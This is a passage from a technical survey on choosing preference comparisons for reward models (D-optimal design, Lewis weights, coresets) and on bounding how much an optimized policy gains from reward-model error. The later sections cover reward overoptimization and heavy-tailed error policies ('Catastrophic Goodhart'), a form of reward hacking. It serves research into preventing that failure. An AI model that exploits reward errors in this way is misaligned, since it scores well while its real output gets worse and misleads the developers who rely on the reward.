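d / (m p(1 − p)) = 50 / (5,000 × 0.1875) = 0.053,

which is a standard deviation of 0.23, against a true margin of 1.10. This calculation assumes that labels are independent Bradley-Terry draws and that the shares don't need rounding to whole numbers of labels. For a pool of 100,000 pairs, all the errors together stay below about five standard deviations, or 1.16, with 95 percent probability. The developer could therefore expect to get the order right on nearly every pair.

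The formula that gave the average squared error of a uniform sample in the previous section gives the maximum squared error under D-optimal design. Under uniform sampling, the error in the estimated margin of a pair with 20 times the typical leverage would have a standard deviation of about 1.03, nearly as large as the true margin.

The guarantee covers only pairs in the pool, but pairs of responses are easy to generate, so a developer who cares about some kind of pair can add examples before computing the design. A large number of features is harder to deal with, because keeping the standard deviation at 0.23 takes 100 labels per feature. A model with 4,096 features needs about 410,000 labels, which would cost over $500,000 at $1.30 each.

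### How Lewis weights lead to the same design

The Lewis weights used for Bradley-Terry coresets preserve sums of absolute margins. Other Lewis weights preserve sums of margins raised to any power q, and leverage scores are the case q = 2. Padmanabhan (2026), in *Computing Lewis Weights to High Precision by Fixed-Point Iteration*, defines the weight of row i for general q as the leverage score of that row after every row is multiplied by its own weight to the power 1/2 − 1/q.

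As q grows, the exponent approaches 1/2. In the limit, the equation becomes wᵢ = wᵢ × zᵢᵀ(Σ wⱼzⱼzⱼᵀ)⁻¹zᵢ, so the factor multiplying wᵢ must be 1 for every row with a positive weight. The weights add up to d, and dividing them by d gives shares under which each of these rows has a leverage of d. This is the condition in Kiefer and Wolfowitz's theorem, so D-optimal design is the limit of Lewis weights as q grows.

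With one feature, the Lewis weight of a pair is proportional to |zᵢ|^q. In a pool of 1,000 narrow pairs, whose responses differ by one unit in length, and 10 wide pairs, whose responses differ by 10 units, sampling by these weights gives the wide pairs 9 percent of the labels at q = 1, 50 percent at q = 2, and 99 percent at q = 4. D-optimal design labels only the wide pairs. A Bradley-Terry coreset must represent the narrow pairs because they account for most of the pool's loss, but if the margin really is proportional to the difference in length, they add almost no information beyond what the wide pairs provide.

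Padmanabhan computed such weights for temperature sensors and ocean buoys, treating groups of measurements as units. As q increased, the designs changed from nearly uniform to nearly D-optimal and captured much of the available information. When some groups then became unavailable, large values of q preserved the most information if few were missing, and smaller values did better as more went missing. For preference data, this suggests a moderate q if annotators may skip some pairs.

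### Rankings and batches

*Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) extends the equivalence theorem from pairs to lists. Each list holds K answers to one question, and an annotator ranks them all. A list contributes the feature differences of all its K(K − 1)/2 pairs to V, and its leverage is the sum of their leverages. Under the best design, the largest leverage of any list is again d. At least one best design uses no more than d(d + 1)/2 different lists (1,275 for 50 features), however many are available.

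The developer computes the shares by solving a convex optimization problem, and annotators can then rank all the chosen lists in parallel. With n rankings from a Plackett-Luce model, the sum of squared margin errors within any list is at most a constant times K⁶d²/n, ignoring a term for the confidence level. Mukherjee and colleagues suspect the dependence on K is too pessimistic.

They also bound the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs. Each pair with true margin Δ contributes at most

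exp(−Δ²n/(CK⁴d) + d),

where C is an unspecified constant. The number of mistakes therefore eventually falls exponentially, but the bound says nothing until n exceeds CK⁴d²/Δ². With K = 2, d = 50 and Δ = 1, that is 40,000C labels.

Their experiments needed far fewer labels. On 2,000 questions from Nectar, a dataset of questions with several AI-written answers each, the design was as accurate with 150 rankings as the next-best method was with 500. On 2,000 questions from Anthropic's human preference dataset, it did as well with 300 comparisons as uniform sampling and the other leading methods did with 1,000. But Mukherjee and colleagues generated the experimental labels from a Plackett-Luce model that they had fitted to each dataset's real feedback, using the same 100 or 36 features. The preference model was therefore correct by construction, which is the most favorable case for experimental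 design.

Choosing which answers to put in each list makes the optimization much larger. There are about 75 million ways to choose 5 responses out of 100. Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*, handle this with a randomized version of the Frank-Wolfe method, which builds the design one subset at a time:

1. Compute the leverage of every pair under the current design.
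2. Draw a random collection of subsets and add up the pair leverages within each.
3. Move some of the labels to the subset with the largest total, choosing the amount that most increases the determinant.
4. Repeat.

The usual method would search all 75 million subsets at each step. Each step adds at most one new subset, so the design stays small enough for annotators to carry out. After T rankings, the average squared margin error over all pairs of items is at most about K⁴d²/T, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Thekumparampil and colleagues report that some of their improvements cut the number of rankings needed on Nectar by a factor of ten.

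In reinforcement learning, the developer also has to produce the behavior to compare. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025), an agent collects pairs of trajectories, or records of its behavior, without asking for labels. The algorithm tracks the determinant that would result from labeling every collected pair. Once that determinant has grown by a fixed factor, the algorithm builds a batch to label, at each step adding the pair that most increases the determinant for the selected pairs. It stops when the selected pairs reach the determinant that labeling each collected pair once would have given, which may take far fewer labels. This greedy selection achieves at least 63 percent of the largest information gain possible with the same number of labels.

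The number of batches grows only with d and the logarithm of the number of rounds T, which suits a developer who orders labels in batches.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that the total reward lost over T rounds by not using the best policy grows no faster than √(κd³T), up to logarithmic factors. Here κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the permitted margins, about 9.5 for margins up to 2 and 150 for margins up to 5. The proof assumes a linear reward, Bradley-Terry labels, and a training routine that nearly maximizes any given reward. The result doesn't guarantee a saving in labels, since earlier work showed that losses growing as √T require on the order of T labels in the worst case. In a simulation of balancing a pole on a cart, with labels computed from the task's true reward, the version with optimal design used far fewer labels than the others and reached the highest reward.

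### Pairs whose order is already clear

D-optimal design reduces uncertainty about every margin, even when it is already clear which response ranks higher. If a margin is almost certainly between 1 and 5, another label could narrow the range but would be unlikely to change the ranking. A margin between −0.2 and 0.3 has a much narrower range, but either response could still rank higher.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, therefore aim to find the sign of every margin in the pool. Their ideal design minimizes the largest value of

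zᵀH⁻¹z / (z·θ)²,

the variance of a pair's margin divided by the square of the true margin, where H is the information matrix per label. The smallest achievable value, ρ*, measures how hard the pool is. Since θ is unknown, their algorithm works in rounds. It estimates θ, sets aside pairs whose order is clear, and designs the next batch for the rest.

Suppose there are d pairs, each measuring a different feature, and every true margin is 1 except one, which is a small number ε. A method that chooses pairs only by uncertainty spreads labels almost evenly and needs about d/ε² of them. Zhao and Jun prove that a simpler, greedy version of their method needs about d + 1/ε². With d = 50 and ε = 0.1, the two methods need about 5,000 and 150 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms.

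They also prove that no method can do much better than ρ*. If all true margins are at most 2, any method that reliably finds every sign needs a number of labels proportional to at least 0.84ρ*. For margins up to 5, the 0.84 drops to 0.05. But the upper bound for their algorithm contains other terms that can be very large. For 50 features, 100,000 pairs and margins up to 2, the formula requires more than 200 million labels for the initial phase alone.

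The greedy version has no such phase. It selects the pair whose confidence interval extends furthest past zero, measured as the interval's half-width minus the absolute value of the estimated margin. Zhao and Jun tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the original human labels. They froze a 2-billion-parameter language model, trained only a linear reward on top of it, and requested labels in batches of 50. On average over 50 runs, the greedy method predicted held-out labels more accurately than five alternatives.

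D-optimal design did well early on but nearly stopped improving later. Choosing the pairs with the smallest estimated margins started slowly but nearly caught up with the greedy method by the end. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects, but their formula for it weights each pair by p(1 − p) at the current estimate, which depends on the labels. These weights may have varied too little to matter, as they would if most margins were small. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a design that adapts to labels and saw no benefit for pairs.

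In a second test, each trained reward model chose the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The greedy method did better than all five alternatives, but some of its leads were within the margin of error, and its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones.

### Tests on neural reward models

Shen and colleagues apply D-optimal design to a neural network by treating the output of the last hidden layer as the features. After each batch of labels, they retrain the network, recompute the features, and choose the next batch using the current model's estimates of p. Finding the subset with the largest determinant is too slow, so they approximate it by calculating how much the determinant would change if they gave each candidate slightly more weight, then picking the candidates with the largest changes.

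That change is proportional to the candidate's leverage score in the candidate pool, with each row scaled by √(p(1 − p)). So their method labels the pairs with the highest information-weighted leverage scores. They note that one could also sample pairs at random in proportion to these scores. That would be leverage-score sampling, as in coreset constructions, but without weights in the training loss.

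They tested eight selection rules on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, a rule chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and an existing reward model labeled them. Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which took earlier labels into account, led to the most accurate rankings of test responses, the most stable results, and the best choices from sets of 500 responses. The rules that did worse included choosing the most uncertain pairs or those with the largest predicted differences, and maximizing the determinant without the p(1 − p) weights.

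The 2016 coreset method of Huggins and colleagues also did worse than experimental design in the tests by Shen and colleagues. This is the most direct comparison of experimental design with coresets, but that coreset method had already done worse than square-root leverage sampling in 2018, and Shen and colleagues didn't test Lewis weights.

All the rules became more efficient when they could compare responses to different prompts, which raised the number of possible pairs from 22,500 to about 25 million per step. Such comparisons are easy for a reward model that scores each response separately. People may find it much harder to say whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre poem, so human labels might not produce the same gain.

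*ActiveUltraFeedback* tests selection at a larger scale. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 language models write responses, and a rule picks two of them for an AI judge to compare. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model estimates the rewards and their uncertainty. The table shows how much some of the rules improved the scores of two models, both trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The first is a reward model, scored on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models identify better responses. The second is a language model trained with DPO, scored by its average on four other benchmarks.

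| How the rule picks two responses | Reward model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.278 | +0.046 |
| Most uncertain preference | +0.297 | +0.016 |
| Two that each look best under random draws of the reward | +0.224 | +0.023 |
| Best and worst under random draws of the reward | +0.312 | +0.127 |
| Largest plausible difference in reward | +0.339 | +0.120 |

The project treats differences below 0.02 in the first column and 0.008 in the second as insignificant. The rule in the table closest to experimental design is choosing the most uncertain preference. By these thresholds, it was no better than random selection for reward models and clearly worse for language models. The project didn't test D-optimal design itself.

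Rules that selected pairs with large differences did best, contrary to the advice to label pairs whose outcomes are uncertain. Part of the reason may be that labels can be most informative at fairly large margins, as in the earlier one-feature example. An AI judge may also make fewer mistakes on such pairs.

Active selection reduced the number of labels needed more for language models than for reward models. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the two large-difference rules beat those trained on 60,000 randomly chosen pairs. With the best rules, reward models needed about 40,000 comparisons, or about a third fewer labels, to match the benchmark scores of reward models trained on the full dataset without active selection.

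In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) compared active and random selection with very few labels. They trained small neural reward models on 12 simulated control tasks, using 8 initial labels and 60 more. The labels came from the true reward, and roughly 5 to 15 percent were wrong. They tested five ways of representing uncertainty about the network, each with random selection and with a rule that chose the comparison expected to reveal the most about the network's parameters.

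Active selection clearly beat random selection for three of the five methods. It didn't help the fourth, which estimates uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network. For Zhou and Biyik's own method, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and they conclude that active selection only matched random selection. Yet the active version of their method matched or beat the active versions of all the others. On their measure of learning speed, active selection added at most 0.12 to any method's score, while their method led two of the others by more than 0.2. With so few labels, how the reward model is fitted could matter more than which pairs are chosen.

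Zhou and Biyik also used labels from crowdworkers. None of the five methods predicted these labels well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences in taste between annotators. Their own method assumes a single set of preferences with normally distributed uncertainty, so it can't represent two groups that want different things.

### Relying on the model or on the pool

This kind of disagreement is a problem for experimental design in general, because the variance formula relies on the Bradley-Terry model. A coreset instead keeps the fit close to the one the whole pool would give, even if no θ describes the labels well.

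D-optimal design can fail on the pool of 1,000 narrow and 10 wide pairs. Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 75 percent of the narrow pairs but only 40 percent of the wide ones, because they like a little extra detail and dislike rambling. A score proportional to length can't represent both preferences. Fitting it to the whole pool gives θ = 0.80, which correctly favors the longer response in the narrow pairs. D-optimal design puts all its labels on the wide pairs and gives θ = −0.04, which favors the shorter response in every pair.

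Total loss on the pool is 619 for the best fit, 700 for a constant reward, and 710 for the reward learned from the D-optimal design. A coreset with ε = 0.05 would guarantee a loss of at most 684. However, the pool's best fit is also badly wrong about the wide pairs, where it predicts that the longer response will almost always win. If a language model trained on this reward began writing much longer responses, the fit from the wide pairs would be safer.

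Using the labels to update the design may not reveal the problem, because each starting estimate in this example leads to labels that seem to support it. A pair's information here is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in length. Starting from θ = 0, the wide pairs are 100 times as informative as the narrow ones, and they still look far more informative at θ = −0.04. Starting from θ = 1.10, the narrow pairs look more informative, and labeling them confirms that estimate.

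Weighting the labels afterwards can't repair a pure D-optimal design, because no weights can make up for pairs that had no chance of selection. With 50 features and 100,000 pairs, the design may use only 1,275 pairs. A developer can avoid this by choosing half the pairs from the design and half uniformly at random. The information matrix is then at least half that of the full design, so the largest standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 0.23 to at most 0.33. Each pair also has at least half the chance of selection it would have under uniform sampling, so its label needs at most twice the weight it would have in a uniform sample of the same size.

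The developer can then train once with the weights and once without. If the preference model is right, the two fits should differ only by noise. In the example with narrow and wide pairs, given plenty of labels, the fits would give about 0.80 with the weights and −0.03 without them. That difference would be a clear sign that a score proportional to length doesn't describe what the annotators want.

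## What a policy can gain from the remaining reward error

Neither a coreset nor an experimental design removes all the error in a learned reward. A language model trained against that reward learns to produce responses that score highly, some because they are good and some because the reward model overrates them. The true reward lost by favoring overrated responses depends less on the average size of the error than on which responses have it.

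### An error limit for every response

Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one, and suppose they differ by at most Δ on every response a policy might choose. Let y* be the truly best response and ŷ the one with the highest score. Then

r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − Δ ≥ r̂(y*) − Δ ≥ r(y*) − 2Δ,

so a policy that maximizes the learned reward loses at most 2Δ. The limit can't be improved. If two responses have true rewards of 0 and 0.2, and errors of +0.1 and −0.1, both score 0.1 and the policy may pick the worse one.

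The argument also works for averages. If the expected reward error under every permitted policy is at most Δ in absolute value, the permitted policy with the highest expected learned reward has an expected true reward at most 2Δ below that of the best permitted policy. Adding a divergence penalty to the objective doesn't change the bound, because the penalty doesn't depend on which reward the developer uses.

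A coreset guarantee leads to a limit on the average squared error over the pool, but not to such a Δ, because the error on a single pair can be much larger than the average. In a pool of 100,000 pairs, for example, an error of 31.6 on one pair and none on the others gives a root-mean-square error of only 0.1. D-optimal design does limit the largest error in the pool, but only if the preference model is correct, and optimization can produce responses unlike any in the pool.

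### How selection raises an average error

An average error still implies something about an optimized policy if the policy stays close to the one that generated the responses. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, so it raises the probability of any response at most N-fold. Let e be the error of a response, π₀ the starting policy and π the best-of-N policy. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

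E_π|e| = E_π₀[(π/π₀)|e|] ≤ √(E_π₀[(π/π₀)²]) × √(E_π₀[e²]).

The ratio π/π₀ averages 1 under the starting policy and never exceeds N, so the first factor is at most √N. The expected error under best-of-100 is therefore at most ten times the root-mean-square error under the starting policy. Calculating the factor exactly gives N/√(2N − 1), which is 7.1 at N = 100.

Some errors come close to this limit. In the earlier example, one response in a thousand wrongly gets the top score. If that score is too high by 1 and all other scores are correct, the root-mean-square error is 0.032. Best-of-1,000 returns such a response 63 percent of the time, so the expected error in the returned response's score is 0.63, compared with an exact limit of 0.71.

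A test with few draws may not reveal the problem. Beirami and colleagues plot a case in which the best-scoring response has a probability of one in 100,000 and the second-best has a probability of one in 1,000. As N grows, the policy's divergence from its starting point levels off, then rises again when N is large enough to find the next rare response. If one of these responses scores high by mistake, the damage appears just as suddenly.

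Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn the inequality into a bound on lost reward. They measure how well the starting policy covers another policy π by

C = E_π[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The coverage C is 1 for the starting policy and 100 for a policy that always gives one response that the starting policy gives 1 percent of the time. Compared with a policy that has coverage C, best-of-N loses at most about C/N + ε√N, where ε is the root-mean-square reward error, ignoring constants, logarithms and the range of the reward. The first term shrinks as N grows because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second term grows with N, and Huang and colleagues construct problems where the loss grows that fast.

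They also prove that any method that can only draw responses from the starting policy and score them with the learned reward loses at least ¼√C times the root-mean-square error in the worst case. With C = 100 and an error of 0.1, that loss is at least 0.25, however much computation the developer uses. Best-of-N doesn't always reach this limit, even with the best choice of N. Its worst-case loss scales with the error to the power ⅔, so an error of 0.01 gives a loss of about 0.046 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

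Huang and colleagues reach the limit, up to a constant factor, with a more cautious rule that chooses each response with probability proportional to π₀(y) × max(0, r̂(y) − λ). The cutoff λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability rises only in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff, and extra draws don't weaken the guarantee.

The results are more favorable to best-of-N when the goal is to win comparisons rather than raise the average reward. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure error by how often the learned and true rewards disagree about which of two typical responses is better. Under best-of-N, this disagreement grows at most N-fold. They prove that with a well-chosen N, best-of-N has the best possible worst-case win rate, up to a logarithmic factor. But if the two rewards disagree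 on 5 percent of pairs, the bound is uninformative once N reaches 20, since 20 × 0.05 = 1. Win rate also doesn't measure how much worse a losing response is, so a disastrous response counts the same as a slightly worse one.

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that picks at random from the top 1/M of the N draws. M limits how much the probability of any response can rise, so the developer can increase N without increasing the risk from reward errors.

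### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

The √N bound covers the worst arrangement of errors, and ordinary errors do much less harm. Suppose that under the starting policy the true reward and the error are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and that their standard deviations are 1 and 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of 1.118, and the highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or 2.80. True reward accounts for four fifths of the variance in the scores, so the selected response has an average true reward of 2.24, compared with 2.51 if responses were selected by true reward. Its average error is 0.56, while the √N bound allows an error of 5.

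With these distributions, more selection always helps. Best-of-1,000 raises the true reward to 2.90, compared with 3.24 for perfect selection.

A similar limit holds for any policy, not only best-of-N, if the error has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with some standard deviation s. If a policy has divergence K from the starting policy, its expected error exceeds the starting policy's by at most s√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves a bound of this form for the gain in reward and examines how errors in the learned reward reduce the true gain. For best-of-100, K is at most 3.6 by the formula, so with s = 0.5 the expected error rises by at most 1.34.

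The root-mean-square error does not show how heavy the tails of the error are. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses a measure that does, a tilted average of the squared error with an adjustable parameter b. At b = 0 it is the ordinary mean, and as b grows it approaches the square of the largest error. With the standard formula, (1/b) log E[exp(be²)], the example of one wrong response in a thousand, with an error of 1, gives 0.001 at b = 0, 0.31 at b = 10, and 1 in the limit. A coreset argument that bounds only the value at b = 0 does not by itself bound the values at larger b.

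The error has a heavy tail if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that some policies then have an arbitrarily high expected score and an arbitrarily small divergence from the starting policy. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the starting policy but very occasionally produces a response with an enormous error.

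For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. Its root mean square is then only 1.73. The table shows two policies that differ from the starting policy only in producing responses with errors above a threshold more often.

| Threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Expected error from these responses | Divergence | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
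| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The second policy gains as much from errors with a much smaller divergence, but its C is a thousand times as large. A limit on the average squared error must therefore be combined with a limit on C or on the ratio π/π₀. Developers usually penalize Kullback-Leibler divergence, which isn't enough when errors are heavy-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues also study selection by a score threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true reward back to the starting policy's level. If the independent error instead has a light enough tail and the true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward grows without limit as the threshold rises.

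Whether the error is independent of the true reward matters as much as the tails. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Almost all extremely high scores then belong to mediocre responses. The paper gives the limiting true reward as 0, but it should be 1, because responses at the top of the mediocre range need the smallest error to reach a given score. With either limit, selecting for higher scores stops helping.

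Researchers tested whether real reward models have heavy tails by using Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores were roughly normal. They also searched for token sequences with high scores. A policy that used the best of these 1 percent of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 and an average score less than 0.03 higher. These results suggest light tails, but a search can miss extreme cases, and the scores of typical texts provide little evidence about whether errors are independent of quality.

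In a linear reward model, the tails of the reward error depend on the features. If training gets the weight on response length slightly wrong, the error is proportional to length, so heavy-tailed lengths generally produce heavy-tailed errors. Limiting the size of the features or the scores prevents this.

### A failure caused by one label

Zhu and colleagues connect the labels directly to the policy. Under their estimation bound, given earlier, the average squared margin error of a linear reward model shrinks in proportion to d/m. They also show that a policy can do badly even when this bound holds.

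Their example has one prompt and four responses. A third feature is zero for all of them, so the table leaves it out.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Of the m comparisons, m − 1 are between A and B, and one is between B and C. The comparisons of A with B determine the weight on the second feature very accurately, but the weight on the first feature depends only on the comparison of B with C. Although C is better by 1, the annotator prefers B with probability σ(−1), or 27 percent. When the annotator does prefer B, the fit makes the first weight as large as permitted, and A and B get the highest scores. A greedy policy, which always gives the response with the highest score, then loses at least 1 compared with D.

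The expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every m above 1, and it approaches 0.27 as m grows. The average squared error over the comparisons still goes to zero, because the badly estimated weight affects only one of them.

A better coreset can't help, because even the full pool gives this fit. The pool's μ is infinite too, since a weight of the right sign on the first feature alone orders the one comparison of B with C correctly and gives all the others a margin of zero. Choosing different pairs to label does help. With 25 labels comparing B with C, the chance that most favor B is below 1 percent, and D-optimal design would put half of all the labels on that pair.

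When the labels are already fixed, Zhu and colleagues recommend pessimism. They take all parameter settings that the estimation bound considers plausible and choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favorable one. In practice, this subtracts a penalty from the expected reward of each policy. The penalty is the radius of the plausible region times

√((φ_π − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ_π − v)),

where φ_π is the policy's average feature vector, Σ is the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the comparisons, and v is a reference point, such as the features of a common response.

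With C as the reference, the penalties for A and B do not shrink as m grows, because only one comparison involves the first feature. The penalty for D shrinks as 1/√m. A pessimistic policy therefore chooses between C and D. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√m. It can learn to choose D even though no annotator saw D, because the comparisons of A with B measure the only feature in which D differs from C.

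The general theorem limits the loss of the pessimistic policy to about twice the penalty of the best policy. The comparisons must cover the features of the best policy's responses, but not every bad response a policy might try. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the resulting rate, √(d/m) times the coverage factor, by more than a constant factor.

The choice of prompts can cause a similar failure. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) proves that learning from uniformly sampled prompts can leave a constant loss with high probability, and proposes choosing prompts actively.

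### When a greedy policy is enough

Pessimism is hard to compute for a neural network. Two years later, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved that a policy can simply trust the fitted reward if training penalizes divergence. They write the strength of the penalty, β, as 1/η, so a larger η means stronger optimization. The policy that maximizes the penalized reward gives each response a probability proportional to

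π₀(y) exp(η r̂(y)).

The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 keeps the ratio π/π₀ between e^(−η) and e^η. It also rules out the rare, enormous errors in the heavy-tailed example.

The penalty also makes the loss quadratic in the reward error. Wu and colleagues show that the policy's value, including the penalty, is below the best possible by at most η times the average squared reward error. This average is taken under a policy that also stays within a factor of e^η of the starting policy. With η = 1 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1 under the starting policy, the loss is at most e × 0.1², or about 0.027. A small error in the scores shifts the probabilities only slightly, and near the optimum a slight shift lowers the value very little.

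This is consistent with the failure of the greedy policy in Zhu and colleagues' example. Suppose the starting policy there gives each of the four responses with equal probability, and η is 1. If the single label comparing B with C favors B and m is large, the fitted weights are about 1.36 and 0.1. The penalized policy then gives A or B 80 percent of the time. It does better than the greedy policy, but its value stays 0.60 below the best possible, no matter how large m is.

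Wu and colleagues avoid this case with a stronger coverage condition. It requires the data to contain every pair of responses that the starting policy might produce, at a frequency not too far below the policy's own. The example violates this condition because D never appears in its comparisons.

| | Pessimistic policy | Greedy policy with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Highest reward | Reward minus divergence/η |
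| What the comparisons must cover | Average features of the best policy | All pairs the starting policy might produce |
| Possible rewards | Linear, with limited parameters | A finite set that includes the true reward, all between 0 and 1 |
| Labels for a loss of at most τ | Proportional to 1/τ² | Proportional to 1/τ |
| Effect of stronger optimization | None in the bound | Labels multiply by about η exp(2η) |

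The last row limits the greedy result to fairly weak optimization. With rewards between 0 and 1, the divergence can't exceed η²/8, which is 0.125 at η = 1. To reach 1.8, the divergence that the formula gives for best-of-16, η must be at least 3.8. The factor 6η exp(2η + 1) in the bound grows from about 120 at η = 1 to about 130,000 at η = 3.8.

Wu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the exponential factor is necessary. They simulated a related setting with six possible responses and η = 1, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for labeling. The greedy method lost slightly more reward than methods that deliberately explore uncertain responses, but its losses grew at a similar rate.

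### Requirements for an end-to-end bound

For a linear reward model, these arguments give a rough bound on how much a policy can gain from reward error, based on the number of labels. Assume that each comparison contains two independent responses from the starting policy, that labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the better response wins with probability p in every pair. By the earlier approximation for large m, the average squared margin error is then about d/(m p(1 − p)). A margin error is the difference between the errors of two independent responses, so the error for a single response has half that variance.

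Now permit only policies that raise the probability of each response at most N-fold. The one with the highest learned reward draws from the top 1/N of responses by score, as in Sriraman and Block's variant. By the change-of-distribution inequality, its expected error is at most √N times the error under the starting policy, and the same is true of the best permitted policy. The 2Δ argument then limits the loss to about

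√(2Nd / (m p(1 − p))).

The table gives this limit for 50 features and p = 0.75, where the true margin is 1.10.

| Labels | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.65 | 1.31 | 3.27 |
| 20,000 | 0.33 | 0.65 | 1.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Each part of the formula corresponds to something a full theorem would need. N stands for coverage. The bound applies only if the comparisons come from the policy where optimization starts, on the same kinds of prompts, and if something keeps the policy from moving beyond the limit set by N. A Kullback-Leibler penalty does this only when the scores are bounded.

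A developer also needs to know the noise level. If annotators pick the better response 65 percent of the time instead of 75, the limit for 20,000 labels and N = 16 falls only from 0.65 to 0.59. But the true margin falls from 1.10 to 0.62, so the possible loss is almost as large as the difference the labels are meant to detect. The developer can estimate the noise by having several annotators label some of the same pairs, which uses some of the labeling budget.

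The amount of optimization allowed must also depend on m. Keeping the limit below 0.5 allows N = 9 with 20,000 labels and N = 46 with 100,000. A policy that draws from the top 1/N has a divergence of log N, so the divergence budget K rises from 2.2 to 3.8. Each doubling of the labels adds only about 0.7 to K.

Replacing the statistical error in this argument with a coreset guarantee makes the result useless. For ε = 0.05 and margins of at most 2, the loss bound allowed a root-mean-square margin error of 1.06. At N = 16, the loss could then be as large as 6.0. That figure includes only the error relative to the model fitted to the fully labeled pool, not that model's own error relative to the true reward.

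Published results come close to an end-to-end theorem, from labels to policy, without using coresets. Zhu and colleagues prove a pessimistic bound of this kind for a linear reward, given coverage. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove guarantees for a policy trained by an algorithm that chooses its own queries, so it can collect missing coverage instead of assuming it. But most work on choosing comparisons addresses only the reward. The criteria that Liu and colleagues survey are meant to make the reward estimate accurate, and Zhao and Jun wrote in February 2026 that the effect of the reward model's accuracy on the final language model was still an open question.

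No published theorem appears to derive a bound on the optimized policy's true reward from a strict coreset of preference labels. The closest candidate is *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (June 2026), which describes itself as the first to use offline experimental design for this purpose. It chooses comparisons in advance, using a criterion tied to how far the final policy falls short of the best one when trained with a divergence penalty. This links the chosen pairs to the policy through a statistical criterion, without a guarantee about the loss on the whole pool.

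## Measured overoptimization when comparisons are few

Without an end-to-end theorem, researchers need experiments to find out how much a policy gains from a small set of comparisons. Having people judge every response would cost too much, so they use a large reward model in place of human annotators and call its score the gold reward. They then train a smaller proxy model on the large model's labels, optimize a policy against the proxy reward, and track the gold reward during optimization.

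### Gains that turn into losses

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, ran the first systematic study of this kind. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the response it scored higher, and a tenth of the labels served as a test set. The researchers then optimized a language model against each proxy, using best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning.

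The gold reward first rose and then fell. If K is the policy's divergence from its starting point and x = √K, these curves fit the gain in gold reward:

- best-of-N: x(α − βx)
- reinforcement learning: x(α − β log x)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at x = α/(2β). With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when K = 6.25, and by K = 25 the policy is no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N curve after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted later results up to N = 60,000.

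The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" shows how the decline happens. With a small proxy, best-of-10 picked "A sponge", while best-of-100 picked a response about tornadoes. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to make it worse, so knowing a safe K for one method is of little help in choosing K for the other. Penalizing divergence had the same effect as stopping training early. Larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimization, and α and β changed smoothly with proxy size.

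### Small comparison sets

The number of comparisons also had an effect, though a less regular one. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. After training on 2,000 comparisons, the average test loss was 0.686, only 1 percent below the 0.693 of a constant reward. With 8,000 it was 0.655. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, so improving the proxies required new comparisons rather than more training.

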